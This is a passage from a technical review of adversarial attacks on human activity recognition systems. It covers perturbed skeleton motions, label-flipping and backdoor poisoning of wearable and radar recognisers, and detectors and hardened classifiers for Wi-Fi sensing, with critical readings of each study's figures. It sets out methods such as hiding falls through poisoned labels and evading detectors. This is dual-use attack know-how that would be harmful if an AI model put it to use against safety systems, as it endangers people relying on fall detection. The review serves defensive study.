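Forcing a specific wrong label took between 1.4 and 38 times as much displacement as causing any error, depending on the classifier. On NTU, it took about 4.5 times as much for all three classifiers. On Kinetics, forcing a specific label changed bone lengths by an average of 27% to 68%, which would make the skeleton look badly distorted in a clean recording.

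Diao and colleagues suggest that SGN is harder to fool because it uses the type of each joint, such as wrist or knee, as well as its position. A later, extended study, *Understanding the Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Human Activity Recognition via Black-box Attack*, tested BASAR on two newer classifiers, CTR-GCN and FR-HEAD. On HDM05, 45% of the attacked motions for CTR-GCN and 93% for FR-HEAD stayed within bone and joint limits, but on NTU only 2% and 11% did.

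### Two viewing studies

Wang and colleagues showed attacked motions to 41 viewers aged 18 to 37, and Diao and colleagues did the same with 50 viewers aged 20 to 54. Viewers in both studies took the same three tests, with small differences in format.

| Test | What each viewer did | SMART | BASAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceitfulness | Watched an attacked motion for six seconds and chose between its true label and the classifier's wrong one | 100 motions; true label chosen 93.32% of the time | 45 motions; true label chosen 79.64% of the time |
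| Naturalness | Watched two attacked versions side by side and chose the more natural, or neither | 50 motions in 100 trials; viewers preferred SMART's full loss to three simpler ones | 60 pairs; 85% of the motions pulled back to natural movement looked more natural |
| Indistinguishability | Watched the original beside a second motion and judged whether the second was different | 100 pairs, some of them identical; attack unnoticed 81.9% of the time | Attack unnoticed 89.90% of the time |

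In the naturalness test, viewers found SMART's perturbations more natural than those of a version that penalised only joint displacement, even though SMART's were generally larger. A limit on perturbation size alone would therefore have ruled out the attack that looked more natural.

In the deceitfulness test, guessing would be right half the time. Viewers chose the true label for 88% of BASAR's motions against ST-GCN but only 67% of those against SGN, about what they would score by recognising a third of the motions and guessing the rest. The attack had probably changed how many of those movements looked, so the classifier's "error" was partly reasonable. Ambiguous labels also contributed to viewers' mistakes. In SMART's study, for example, some viewers described a hop as a jump.

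The indistinguishability figures need more caution. Wang and colleagues discarded viewers who judged fewer than 80% of the identical pairs correctly. This removes people who often report changes that aren't there, but someone who always answered "no change" would pass with a perfect score and make the attack look invisible.

A viewer may also suspect a change but not report it. Suppose the remaining viewers wrongly reported a change in 2% of identical pairs and caught 18% of the attacks. By the Gaussian detection formula, viewers with the same eyesight but a lower threshold for reporting a change, who were wrong on 20% of identical pairs, would catch about 62% of the attacks.

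The 81.9% also depends on the classifier. The 2019 version states that the viewing study used only attacks on 2s-AGCN. In a separate comparison on HDM05, Wang and colleagues tested SMART against two older attacks, which they had tuned to similar success rates:

| Classifier | SMART unnoticed | IAA unnoticed | CIASA unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRNN | 42% | 37% | 32% |
| ST-GCN | 90% | 88% | 90% |
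| 2s-AGCN | 81% | 35% | 49% |

Viewers noticed most attacks on HRNN, regardless of the attack method, and missed most attacks on ST-GCN. SMART's clear advantage was on 2s-AGCN, the classifier used in the main study. These differences between classifiers also weaken Diao and colleagues' claim that BASAR is harder to notice than SMART, because the comparison is between BASAR's average over other classifiers, including ST-GCN, and SMART's result on 2s-AGCN.

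Both studies showed viewers only untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong label. Neither showed them targeted attacks, which aim for a specific wrong label, such as "sitting" for a fall. BASAR's measurements suggest that viewers would notice targeted attacks more often, but how much more often is unknown.

### Using a model of natural motion

Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Preserving Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition*, argue that older attacks are visible because of how they search for a perturbation. These attacks fit the perturbation to one motion and try to stay close to it, but most motions close to a natural one are unnatural. They also follow the classifier's gradients, which show how to change the label but contain no information about how bodies move. This produces fine jitter, which noisy datasets have helped to hide. People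 will see the jitter more easily as motion tracking improves.

An attack from June 2026 uses a diffusion model, a network that learns what natural movement looks like for each label by learning to remove noise from motions. The attacker picks a wrong label at random and adds noise to the original motion and to the attacked copy. The model then takes one denoising step on each, given the true label for the original and the wrong label for the copy. The attacker uses the difference between the two results to alter the copy, and repeats the process with different amounts of noise until the classifier's label changes. Any wrong label counts as success, even if it isn't the one the attacker picked.

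Chang and colleagues compared the attack with older ones on classifiers protected by randomised smoothing. Lower scores are meant to be better for every measure in the table except success. The jitter score measures abrupt changes in movement, and the distribution distance compares the accelerations of attacked and clean motions as groups.

| Dataset and attack | Success | Jitter score | Distribution distance | Bone-length variation |
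|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100STYLE, diffusion | 100% | 16.4 | 19.6 | 3.1 |
| 100STYLE, SMART | 34.2% | 111.3 | 206.4 | 4.0 |
| 100STYLE, basic iterative method | 79.2% | 169.3 | 166.0 | 15.1 |
| HDM05, diffusion | 99.8% | 184.5 | 21.1 | 30.4 |
| HDM05, SMART | 72.9% | 991.5 | 145.0 | 35.8 |
| HDM05, basic iterative method | 90.2% | 1,284.6 | 124.7 | 125.9 |
| NTU, diffusion | 100% | 395.8 | 10.5 | 39.9 |
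| NTU, SMART | 67.6% | 403.9 | 432.7 | 36.9 |
| NTU, basic iterative method | 95.1% | 399.0 | 3.7 | 40.3 |

SMART does much worse here than in its own study, partly because the random noise in the defence makes the slopes unreliable. When Chang and colleagues averaged SMART's slopes over that noise, its success on one 100STYLE classifier rose from 43% to 81%, but its jitter score also rose from 98 to 341. The diffusion attack avoided this trade-off between success and smoothness, reaching 100% success on the same classifier with a jitter score of 16.

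Chang and colleagues define their jitter score, which they call physiological naturalness, as the average over time of the fourth derivative of joint position. Taken literally, positive and negative values would cancel, and the score would depend only on the start and end of the motion. They presumably use magnitudes. Even then, smoother motion scores better, and a figure that never moved would get a perfect score.

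In another test, volunteers were asked to pick out the suspicious motions from a mix of attacked and clean ones with the same label. This test is closer to what a carer would face than a side-by-side comparison. Volunteers picked the diffusion attack's motions least often, but the study doesn't report how many people took part.

### How noisy data hide an attack

The jitter scores of the three attacks differ by a factor of ten on the clean 100STYLE recordings but are almost the same on NTU, because the depth camera's own errors are much larger than whatever the attacks add. The basic iterative method even gets a better distribution distance than the diffusion attack on NTU. Wang and colleagues and Diao and colleagues left NTU and Kinetics out of their viewing studies because people couldn't reliably tell tracking errors from attacks.

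The published results on human viewers therefore come from recordings in which an attack is unusually easy to see. Attacks would be harder to see in data from a cheap home camera with poor tracking, including attacks that aim for a particular wrong label and would stand out in motion-capture data.

### A program can see what a viewer misses

A program can measure a 2% change in the length of a moving forearm, which is too small for people to judge by eye. BASAR's untargeted attacks on MS-G3D changed bone lengths on HDM05 by 1.78% on average, or about 4.5 mm in a 25 cm forearm. Suppose tracking errors give the measured length a standard deviation of 1 mm, and the attack's changes vary independently from frame to frame. The attack would raise the standard deviation to about 4.6 mm, which a program would detect easily in a six-second recording. If a poor camera gave a standard deviation of 10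 mm, the attack would raise it only to about 11 mm, and the program would need several recordings to detect the attack reliably.

An attack that preserves bone lengths passes a bone-length check, but a program can test other properties. Jitter adds high-frequency energy, and Chang and colleagues show that older attacks have far more of this energy than clean motion. The diffusion attack's spectrum stays close to that of clean motion, so the attack would probably escape a simple frequency test. On the two cleaner datasets, its distribution distance is much lower than that of older attacks. But having the lowest distance of the attacks compared is not enough to support Chang and colleagues' claim that its motions are indistinguishable from clean ones.

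Improving one property of the motion can also make another worse. When the diffusion attack used only small amounts of noise, its jitter score was 13.3 and its bone-length variation was 3.2. With only large amounts, bone-length variation fell to 1.6 and feet slid along the ground less often, but the jitter score rose to 30.4. An attacker who tunes the motion to pass one check might therefore fail another.

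A program that checks only whether a motion keeps to human bone lengths and joint angles can miss changes that people see. On HDM05, most of BASAR's untargeted attacks on SGN stayed within these limits, yet Diao and colleagues found large visible differences from the originals. Such an attack might fool a viewer who sees only the altered motion, but someone who compared it with the original would notice the change.

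## Attacks planted in the training data

An attacker who corrupts a recogniser's training data doesn't have to tamper with the sensor or its signal afterwards, because the recogniser learns the error and makes it on unaltered windows. Training data are fairly easy to reach because collecting them takes many people and many hours. Singha, Bi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Securing Contrastive mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition against Adversarial Label Flipping* that false labels could come from the people who make the recordings, from data a company buys, or from a contractor who trains the model.

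### Random flips

The outlier detectors that caught Frederickson and colleagues' poisoned points would miss flipped labels, because the readings themselves are genuine. The only sign of tampering is a label that doesn't match the movement.

*Label Flipping Data Poisoning Attack Against Wearable Human Activity Recognition System* describes an attacker who gives random wrong labels to a random set of windows, trains a model on the result, and repeats this to find the most harmful set. The researchers tested on the UCI phone dataset, which has six activities, but used only one set per test, so they measured the effect of random mislabelling without the search.

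| Labels flipped | Simple neural network | Decision tree | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 86% | 92% | 96% |
| 1% | 93% | 83% | 92% | 93% |
| 5% | 77% | 65% | 84% | 83% |
| 15% | 39% | 35% | 56% | 55% |
| 30% | 19% | 18% | 27% | 27% |

Flipping 30% of the training labels brought the accuracy of two of the models close to the 16.7% expected from guessing. Their errors were spread over all the activities, so the effect was close to denial of sensing.

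The decline is steeper than random flips should cause. With 30% of the labels flipped, 70% of the walking windows are still labelled "walking", and each wrong label appears on only about 6% of them. A decision tree that had memorised these data should still be right about 60% of the time, but the reported accuracy is 18%. Something other than the stated share of flips may have contributed.

Singha and colleagues found that accuracy fell more slowly in a radar system that recognises six hand gestures. Flipping 20% of the labels at random reduced accuracy from 96–98% to about 70%. They compared ordinary training with contrastive learning, which trains a network to represent recordings similarly if they share a label and differently if they don't. Contrastive learning was more accurate on clean data (97.9% compared with 96.4%) but lost accuracy faster as more labels were flipped.

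Part of the reason is that contrastive learning uses labels in pairs. With 20% random flips and six equally common gestures, two recordings that share a label show the same gesture only 65% of the time ($0.8^2 + 5\times0.04^2$). In the other 35% of these pairs, the network learns to treat different gestures as alike.

### Flips between chosen activities

An attacker can also limit label swaps to chosen activities. *Adaptive and Robust Data Poisoning Detection and Sanitization in Wearable IoT Systems* (Mithsara, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of sitting and standing, whose readings are so alike that a wrong label is hard to spot.

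Singha and colleagues tested swaps between gestures that follow the same path in opposite directions, such as push and pull, and between gestures with different paths. Both kinds of swap lowered overall accuracy less than random flips did. Same-path swaps did more damage than different-path swaps, especially to the contrastive model. Every gesture was equally common in their data, so misclassifying every example of one gesture would lower overall accuracy by up to 16.7 percentage points. The drop would be smaller for a rare activity, which would make the attack much harder to notice.

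### How a recogniser can miss every fall and still score well

Recall is the share of an activity's windows that the recogniser labels correctly. If activity $c$ makes up a fraction $\beta_c$ of the test windows and has recall $r_c$, overall accuracy is

$$A = \sum_c \beta_c r_c .$$

If an attack lowers the recall for falls from $r$ to $r'$ and doesn't change recall for the other activities, accuracy drops by $\beta(r-r')$, where $\beta$ is the share of windows that are falls. The drop can't exceed $\beta$. With 100 falls in 10,000 windows, $\beta$ is 1%, so missing every fall lowers accuracy by at most one percentage point. If the recogniser caught 90 of the 100 falls before the attack, the drop is 0.9 points.

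When an attacker alters the input to a finished model, forcing a chosen error takes at least as large a change as causing any error. With poisoned labels, a chosen error can be harder to detect because it can lower overall accuracy less. Suppose 100 of 10,000 training windows are falls and an attacker can change 100 labels. Relabelling every fall as "sitting" leaves the model no correctly labelled falls to learn from, but lowers accuracy by no more than one point. Changing 100 labels at random would affect only about one fall, yet in the wearable study, flipping 1% of labels lowered accuracy by up to three points.

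Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, uses the limit β to argue that overall accuracy can't reveal attacks on rare classes. In an example with traffic sounds, Dahme changed 48 of about 9,600 labels from "truck" to "car". The classifier then labeled 95.7% of trucks as cars, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

This example is less convincing than the arithmetic. Trucks made up 2.7% of the recordings, so if the classifier had recognised most of them before the attack, accuracy should have dropped by about two points. It may never have recognised many, since cars made up 84.4% of the recordings and a classifier that always output "car" would have been nearly as accurate.

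Even a small drop in accuracy may be detectable. For a recogniser that is 95% accurate, the sampling error on 10,000 test windows is only about 0.2 percentage points. A one-point loss is hard to notice mainly because accuracy also varies between training runs and the developer may have no clean model for comparison.

Measuring recall separately for each activity reveals the attack immediately, because recall for falls drops from 90% to zero. A partial attack is harder to detect. If the test contains only ten falls, a drop in recall from 90% to 70% means the recogniser missed two more falls, which could easily be chance.

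The test labels also have to be correct. If the developer tests on part of the poisoned data, the falls in the test are labelled "sitting" too, and the recogniser's errors are counted as correct. A small test set with labels checked against video would avoid this.

### Finding and repairing flipped labels

The wearable study's defence relies on a small set of trusted recordings. It finds the nine trusted windows most similar to each new window and replaces the new window's label with the most common label among the nine. With 15% of labels flipped, this raised the neural network's accuracy from 39% to 91%. With 30% flipped, all four models recovered to between 82% and 89% accuracy.

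The study doesn't report how many flipped labels the method corrected or how many correct labels it made wrong. Its nearest-neighbour votes were more than 90% accurate, so it could have made up to one correct label in ten wrong. The trusted windows also came from the same training set as the poisoned ones, whereas a company that records its trusted data in a laboratory would have to use it to check the labels of people who weren't recorded there.

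Singha and colleagues' defence needs no trusted data. The network first learns, without using the labels, which recordings resemble each other. Each recording's 250 nearest neighbours then vote on its label, and the system trains mainly on recordings whose given label agrees with the vote. Accuracy was 98.8% with no attack. Whichever attack they used, it hardly changed with up to 20% of labels flipped and stayed above 90% with 40% flipped. They report accuracy after filtering, but no detection or false-alarm rate.

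Random flips did the least damage to this defence, which still reached over 90% accuracy when 80% of the labels were wrong. With 80% random flips among six gestures, the correct label remains on 20% of recordings and each of the five wrong labels appears on 16%, so the correct label still wins the vote. If the attacker instead swaps labels between two gestures, all the wrong votes go to one label. With 40% of labels flipped, the correct label then leads by 60% to 40%, compared with 60% to 8% for random flips, and it loses the vote once more than 50% are flipped.

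The vote could fail for a rare activity even without an attack. If a dataset has only 100 falls, each fall has at most 99 others among its 250 neighbours, so recordings of sitting could outnumber them. Singha and colleagues had about 1,000 training recordings of each gesture, so their results don't cover this case.

Mithsara and colleagues asked three language models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini) whether a stretch of motion data matched its label and, if not, what the label should be. They told the models to reason step by step in the role of an expert, and tested prompts with zero, one and three examples of each activity.

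| Examples of each activity | Flipped labels detected | Detected labels repaired correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83–100% | 13–97% |
| One | 97–100% | 93–100% |
| Three | 100% | 100% |

The ranges cover three models and three datasets. With no examples, GPT-4 repaired 83–97% of the flips it detected, while the other two models repaired at most 32%. The only flip GPT-4 missed was a window of standing data labelled "sitting". GPT-3.5 missed the same swap on another dataset, even with one example of each activity. This supports the idea that swaps between similar activities are harder to detect.

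However, every label in the test was wrong, so a program that always answered "flipped" would also detect 100%. These scores therefore don't measure false alarms. They also appear to be based on one verdict for each of the 30 possible swaps among six activities. Because the researchers tested the models on separate stretches of data, they report neither the share of labels flipped in a training set nor a loss of accuracy.

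GPT-4 was also slow, taking 12 to 25 seconds per answer, compared with about 0.01 seconds for a trained nearest-neighbour model. At 20 seconds each, checking the 7,352 training windows in the UCI phone dataset one by one would take about 41 hours.

### Backdoors

A backdoored recogniser gives correct labels until a trigger chosen by the attacker appears in its input. The attacker adds examples to the training data that contain the trigger δ and carry her label $t$. Training then minimises

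$$\sum_{\text{clean}} J(x,y) + \sum_{\text{poisoned}} J(x+\delta,t),$$

where $J$ is the loss. A model that makes both sums small labels $x$ as $y$ and $x+\delta$ as $t$. A test on clean windows measures only the first behaviour, so neither overall accuracy nor recall for each activity has to change.

Bi, Singha and colleagues (*Physical Backdoor Attacks against mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition*) used a small passive metal reflector worn on the body to trigger a backdoor in a radar system that recognises six hand gestures. Unlike most attacks made while a radar is in use, this one changes the real echo, so the attacker needs no access to the system's computer, but must supply training data and know the recogniser's general design.

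The attack poisons only some frames of each recording, which the researchers chose by measuring how much each frame affected a substitute model's answer. To position the reflector, they used an objective similar to Frederickson and colleagues', which rewards a large effect on the features the network extracts and penalizes changes to the heat map. With both methods, the attack produced the attacker's chosen label 84% of the time, compared with 48% with neither.

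| Gesture → chosen label | Chosen label | Any wrong label | Accuracy on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push → pull; left swipe → right swipe | Over 80% | About 90% | About 95%; about 90% |
| Push → right swipe; push → anticlockwise turn | Over 60% in one case, over 70% in the other | 85–90% | Over 90% |

These results are for an injection rate of 0.4, but Bi and colleagues don't say what that is a share of. It could mean 40% of the examples of one gesture, which would be about 7% of a dataset with six equally common gestures. It could also mean 40% of the whole training set, which a single dishonest contributor could hardly supply.

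Bi and colleagues call the attack stealthy because the reflector barely changes how the heat map looks and works almost as well under clothing, with 82% success. Accuracy on clean data is weaker evidence of stealth. The original recogniser was 99.4% accurate, so a drop to between 90% and 95% could alert a developer who had trained a clean version. They suggest training a detector to recognise the reflector's echo, but they didn't test one.

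A backdoor can also cause errors on clean inputs when the activity is rare. Dahme added a trigger to the 48 relabelled truck recordings, about a quarter of the trucks in the training set. The classifier then labelled 94.9% of trucks as cars, whether or not the trigger was present. An attacker who tried to hide a backdoor among a few dozen falls might likewise make the classifier miss most falls, even without the trigger, and a check of each activity's recall would expose the attack.

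### A "backdoor" without poisoned data

*Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data* (Chathoth and Lee, 2025) describes triggers for motion sensors that differ from one window to the next. The paper calls this a backdoor attack, but it is an evasion attack, because none of the classifier's training data is poisoned. The attacker trains a second network to compute a small perturbation for each window, then uses it to alter the readings before they reach the classifier.

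The attack produced the chosen label on 96–99% of windows in the MotionSense phone dataset and 95–97% in the UCI dataset. It never changes the classifier, so accuracy on clean data stays the same. The average change to a reading was 0.09–0.13 on UCI. On MotionSense, it was 0.08 for one target label but 0.18–0.20 for the other five. Chathoth and Lee used the 0.08 figure when they compared the attack with simpler methods.

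When the attacker had only a tenth of the data, none of it from the classifier's training set, the success rate stayed at 95–96%, but the average perturbation rose to between 0.74 and 0.77. The random noise that Chathoth and Lee used for comparison changed the data by 0.5 on average, so the perturbations were no longer small by their measure.

Two defences designed to counter backdoors failed. One looks for separate clusters in the classifier's inner layers, and the other removes parts of the network that seem unnecessary for classifying clean data. Their failure is weak evidence of how hard real backdoors are to detect, because this classifier had no planted behaviour to find or remove.

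### When each attack can be noticed

| Attack | When data are collected | When the model is tested | When the system is used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | Many labels disagree with similar windows | Overall accuracy drops | Errors on many activities |
| Flips in a rare activity | A few labels disagree, less clearly if the activities are alike | Recall for that activity drops | The activity goes unreported |
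| Backdoor | The trigger appears with a label that doesn't fit the movement | Often nothing, unless the test includes the trigger | Errors only while the trigger is present |
| Chathoth and Lee's perturbations | Nothing | Nothing | Small changes to the attacked windows |

Checking labels when they arrive is the only one of these opportunities that comes before the model has learned anything false. For stored data, Dahme proposes signing a digital fingerprint of the dataset at each stage, so that any later change to a label can be detected. This would expose an intruder who edits the files, but not a volunteer who sat down and labelled the window "standing", because her label was already false when it was first signed.

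## Detectors, hardened classifiers and attackers who adapt

Clean training labels don't protect a recogniser from altered windows once it is in use. A defender can try to detect those windows, or can harden the classifier, which means training it to label them correctly. Either defence may stop an attacker who doesn't know about it but fail against an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence.

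### Comparing the noise with a shuffled copy

A test of total energy can't distinguish a well-aimed perturbation from random noise of the same size. *Noise, Why Can't You Bend?* (Shahriar, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) presents NoiFi, a detector for channel state information (CSI) designed to tell them apart. NoiFi compares the noise in a window with shuffled copies of it, which have the same energy because they contain the same numbers in a different order.

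NoiFi first passes the window through an autoencoder, a network trained to remove noise from clean CSI. It subtracts the cleaned window from the original, which leaves an estimate of the noise, η, including any perturbation. It then shuffles the values in η at random to make five variants, $\eta_1$ to $\eta_5$. Next, it feeds η and the variants into the activity classifier, but stops just before the last layer, where the network represents each input as a list of 512 numbers, $F(\eta)$. The score is the average distance between the list for the original noise and the lists for the variants:

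$$s = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\|F(\eta)-F(\eta_i)\|_2 .$$

If the score exceeds a threshold chosen on clean data, NoiFi flags the window.

The shuffled variants cluster together whether or not there is an attack. Ordinary noise falls within the cluster, because shuffling it only produces more ordinary noise. An attacker's perturbation falls well outside it, because its effect depends on each change being in the right place. In the earlier wearable example, shuffling the well-aimed perturbation would typically remove about 99% of its effect on the score gap.

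The defender needs clean recordings of every activity and access to the classifier's inner layers, but doesn't need examples of attacks. She also has to be sure that nobody has poisoned the recordings.

### What NoiFi caught

The main test on human activity used the UT-HAR dataset. For each attack, Shahriar and colleagues made 100 perturbations and set the threshold to allow a false-alarm rate of about 1%. In the black-box tests, the attacker computed the perturbations on a substitute, a slimmer version of the real network.

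| Attack | White-box attacks that fooled the classifier | White-box attacks detected | Black-box attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method (FGSM) | 72% | 45% | 45% |
| Basic iterative method | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Projected gradient descent (PGD) | 100% | 99% | 84% |
| Universal perturbation | 72% | 100% | 100% |

On a second dataset, NoiFi's detection rate was between 93% and 100% for every attack. That dataset records a robot arm making eight kinds of movement, so the result is weak evidence about people.

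Shahriar and colleagues attribute NoiFi's low detection rate for FGSM to the weakness of the attack, which sometimes produces perturbations with little adversarial effect. This can't be the whole explanation, because out of 100 white-box FGSM windows, 72 fooled the classifier and NoiFi flagged only 45, so at least 27 fooled the classifier and escaped detection.

All four white-box perturbations had nearly the same length, so length does not explain the differences in harm shown in the table. The two iterative attacks did more harm than FGSM and were much easier to detect. But the universal perturbation did no more harm than FGSM, and NoiFi caught it every time. When the researchers switched to a different network design on the robot-arm data, FGSM became easier to detect than the iterative attacks. Detectability therefore depends on the classifier as well as on the attack's strength.

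NoiFi's advantage over older detectors is also smaller than its designers claim. They report that it improved the average detection rate over NoiSec, their own earlier detector, by 97% for white-box attacks and 147% for black-box attacks. But the rates in their results average 93% for NoiFi and 81% for NoiSec on white-box attacks, and 89% for NoiFi and 77% for NoiSec on black-box attacks. On human activities alone, NoiSec did slightly better, detecting 89% to NoiFi's 83%.

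NoiFi did better than NoiSec when the clean data contained unusual noise. The researchers compared them by AUROC, the chance that a random attacked window scores higher than a random clean one. With short bursts of noise in the clean windows, NoiFi's AUROC was 0.979 and NoiSec's was 0.904. A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many attacks. For white-box FGSM attacks on UT-HAR, NoiFi's AUROC was 0.96, but it missed more than half of the attacks at the chosen threshold.

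The evidence on false alarms is thin because the "clean" windows in the main tests contained shuffled copies of the attack perturbations, which is the kind of noise NoiFi is built to accept. Real noise often has a pattern. If someone starts using a walking frame, the autoencoder may fail to reproduce the new movement, and part of it will end up in η. Shuffling would destroy that pattern too, so NoiFi might wrongly flag the movement as an attack.

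The tests also used few clean windows. The published precision figures repeat the AUROC values, but the F1 scores, which combine precision and the detection rate, imply at most one false alarm per 100 clean windows in the UT-HAR tests. One false alarm in 100 windows is compatible with an underlying false-alarm rate as high as about 5%.

The perturbations may not have been subtle either. On UT-HAR they had an L2 norm of about 130 across 45,000 readings, a root-mean-square change of roughly 0.6 per reading. Shahriar and colleagues don't state the scale of the readings in the main tests. In a later test, they scale the readings to lie between 0 and 1 and allow changes of at most 0.15. If the main tests used the same scale, the typical change was more than half the full range, and detecting it would be much less impressive.

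NoiFi is fast enough to use. It took about 10 milliseconds per window on a desktop computer with a graphics card, though it would take longer on a cheap household sensor. It spends most of that time running the classifier on the shuffled variants, so adding variants slows it down proportionally.

### An attacker who knows about the detector

Shahriar and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew how NoiFi calculates its score. Like the attacker in Frederickson and colleagues' objective, this attacker balanced damage against the risk of being detected. The more weight the attacker gave to a low NoiFi score, the less often the attacks fooled the classifier, at every perturbation limit. NoiFi still separated the successful attacks from clean windows with an AUROC close to 1.

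This is better evidence than most sensing studies offer, but it comes from one dataset and one type of attack. The researchers describe the attacker as fully adaptive, yet the attack's objective covered only the shuffling and scoring, not the autoencoder. They also left out attacks that rely on repeated queries, which they considered too slow for live CSI, although one such attack took 242 milliseconds, well within a two-second window. An attacker who prepares a universal perturbation in advance has no such time limit.

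Image detectors, including the one by Metzen and colleagues, have often failed against attackers who take them into account. Tramèr (2021) reports in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that later re-evaluations completely broke many published detectors, including several studied by Carlini and Wagner in 2017.

Tramèr gives a mathematical reason to distrust strong claims about detection. If a detector labels a clean input correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within distance ε of it, then one can build a classifier that never rejects inputs and correctly labels every version within ε/2.

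The construction classifies an altered input $x'$ that lies within ε/2 of the clean input $x$. If the detector accepts $x'$, the construction returns the label of $x'$. If the detector rejects $x'$, the construction searches everything within ε/2 of $x'$ for an input that the detector accepts, and returns that input's label. The search always succeeds, because $x$ is close enough and the detector accepts it. The label is always correct, because anything within ε/2 of $x'$ is within ε of $x$, and the detector never accepts a wrong label there.

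For example, suppose a detector protects 90% of tiny photographs against changes of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255. Then a classifier must exist that is right on 90% of them under changes of up to 4 levels. When Tramèr was writing, the best such classifier trained without extra data was right on about 79%. Of the 14 published detectors Tramèr examined, 12 implied classifiers far better than any that existed, although none of their designers had claimed such a breakthrough.

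Searching every nearby input is far too slow with a neural network, so the construction can't produce a practical classifier. Tramèr replies that a lack of data seems to hold back robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does, and the construction needs no extra data. The theorem also covers only detectors that withstand every possible change within a given distance, so it doesn't rule out a detector that catches only common attacks, which can still be useful.

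The theorem is a reason for caution about NoiFi. If NoiFi could stop every attack that changes readings by up to 0.15, the theorem's construction would give a classifier that withstands any change of up to 0.075. Shahriar and colleagues don't claim to have found the basis for one. Their adaptive test makes NoiFi promising, but other researchers would need to try to break it before a manufacturer could rely on it.

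### 43,200 decisions a day

A sensor that classifies consecutive two-second windows makes 43,200 decisions a day. A detector that checks each one with a false-alarm rate of 1% raises about 432 false alarms a day, even without any attacks. If an attacker alters ten windows in one day and the detector catches all ten, only 10 of that day's 442 alarms, or about 2%, are real. A carer would probably have stopped checking the alarms long before then.

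The defender can reduce false alarms by raising an alarm only after the detector flags several windows. The table assumes a false-alarm rate of 1%, independent errors and an attack that lasts just long enough that it could trigger an alarm. The last two columns use NoiFi's per-window detection rates for two of the black-box attacks, 90% and 45%.

| Alarm rule | False alarms a day | Attack caught at 90% per window | Attack caught at 45% per window |
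|---|---|---|---|
| One flagged window | 432 | 90% | 45% |
| Two in a row | About 4 | 81% | 20% |
| Three in a row | One every 23 days | 73% | 9% |
| Any three out of five | Less than one every two days | 99% | 41% |

The last rule is a good compromise for attacks of ten seconds or more. It allows two misses, so it catches more attacks than requiring three detections in a row, and it still removes nearly all the false alarms.

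Real false alarms are unlikely to be independent, however. A visitor's unfamiliar gait or a new fan in the room could affect many windows in succession. Suppose that after each false alarm, the next window has a 50% chance of being another. The 432 flagged windows would then form about 216 runs, and a quarter of those runs would last at least three windows. Requiring three in a row would leave 54 false alarms a day instead of one every 23 days. The average rate alone doesn't show whether the rule will work, so a manufacturer has to measure how false alarms cluster in real homes.

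Waiting for more windows is also a problem when the important event is a single fall, which lasts a second or two and may occupy only one window. An intruder with access to the sensor's software could alter only that window. Any rule that requires two flagged windows would miss this attack, however good the detector is.

An attacker who interferes by radio is easier to catch this way. She doesn't know when the person will fall, so she has to keep interfering for hours, which gives the detector thousands of chances to detect it.

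A system could respond to one flagged window by asking the person whether she is all right instead of making an emergency call. But 432 questions a day would be too many. The false-alarm rate would have to be under 0.0023% to bring that below one a day. Demonstrating such a rate with 95% confidence would take about 130,000 clean windows with no false alarms, or three days of recordings that are typical of the home.

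Checking later windows may be more practical. Someone who falls and can't get up will still be on the floor in those windows, so an attacker would have to keep altering the data to hide the fall for as long as the person needed help. Waiting for later windows would, however, delay the alarm.

### Training for consistent answers

Hardening aims to get the right label from an altered window, so the system can carry on without raising an alarm. In an early study of this for Wi-Fi, Yang, Zou and Xie (2022), in *SecureSense*, trained a classifier on three versions of each window: the original, one with random noise and one altered by FGSM. The classifier outputs a list of probabilities for each version, $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$. With $\bar p$ as their average, the training penalises disagreement between them:

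$$L = J(x,y) + \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i\,\|\,\bar p).$$

Here $J$ is the usual classification loss on the original window. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much one list of probabilities differs from another and is zero when they match. SecureSense is similar to TRADES but also includes random noise.

The researchers recorded six activities, including falling, with two ordinary routers. The strongest FGSM attack lowered an undefended classifier's accuracy from 96.6% to 4.5%. Under the same attack, SecureSense was 80.3% accurate. On clean data, its accuracy was 98.1%, slightly higher than the undefended classifier's. When the researchers chose the strength of each attack at random, SecureSense's accuracy averaged 94%.

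Yang and colleagues tested only random noise, FGSM and a combination of the two, and left out the iterative attacks that can succeed where FGSM fails. SecureSense's accuracy rose from 98.1% to 98.9% under the mildest FGSM attack, which suggests that the test was weak, because a successful attack should lower accuracy. They also didn't test an adaptive attack, and they left attack detection to future work.

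### When the attacker reaches one antenna

SecureSense also provides some evidence on whether untouched sensors protect a classifier. In a separate task, identifying 12 people by their gait, the researchers compared FGSM attacks on all three pairs of antennas with attacks on just one. These are the accuracies of the undefended classifier:

| Largest change to each reading | All antennas attacked | One antenna attacked |
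|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 90.8% |
| 0.05 | 65.0% | 85.9% |
| 0.10 | 43.6% | 80.0% |
| 0.15 | 23.8% | 74.0% |
| 0.30 | 4.6% | 49.5% |

For the same size of change, attacking one antenna does less damage than attacking all three, mostly because the attacker controls only a third of the numbers. She should need to change each number about three times as much to do the same damage. A change of 0.30 on one antenna left 49.5% accuracy, not much more than the 43.6% left by 0.10 on all three. The same is roughly true of 0.15 on one antenna and 0.05 on all three. Yang and colleagues instead conclude that a system with several views of the same activity is more robust because the model can rely on the clean ones.

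The clean antennas therefore seem to dilute the attack, with little sign that the classifier detects a mismatch between their signals and the altered one. A separate program that compares the antennas might detect it better, since their signals are related and only one has changed. It wouldn't help against an attacker who alters the transmitter's pilot signals, because that changes what every antenna receives.

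### Hardening against more than one attack

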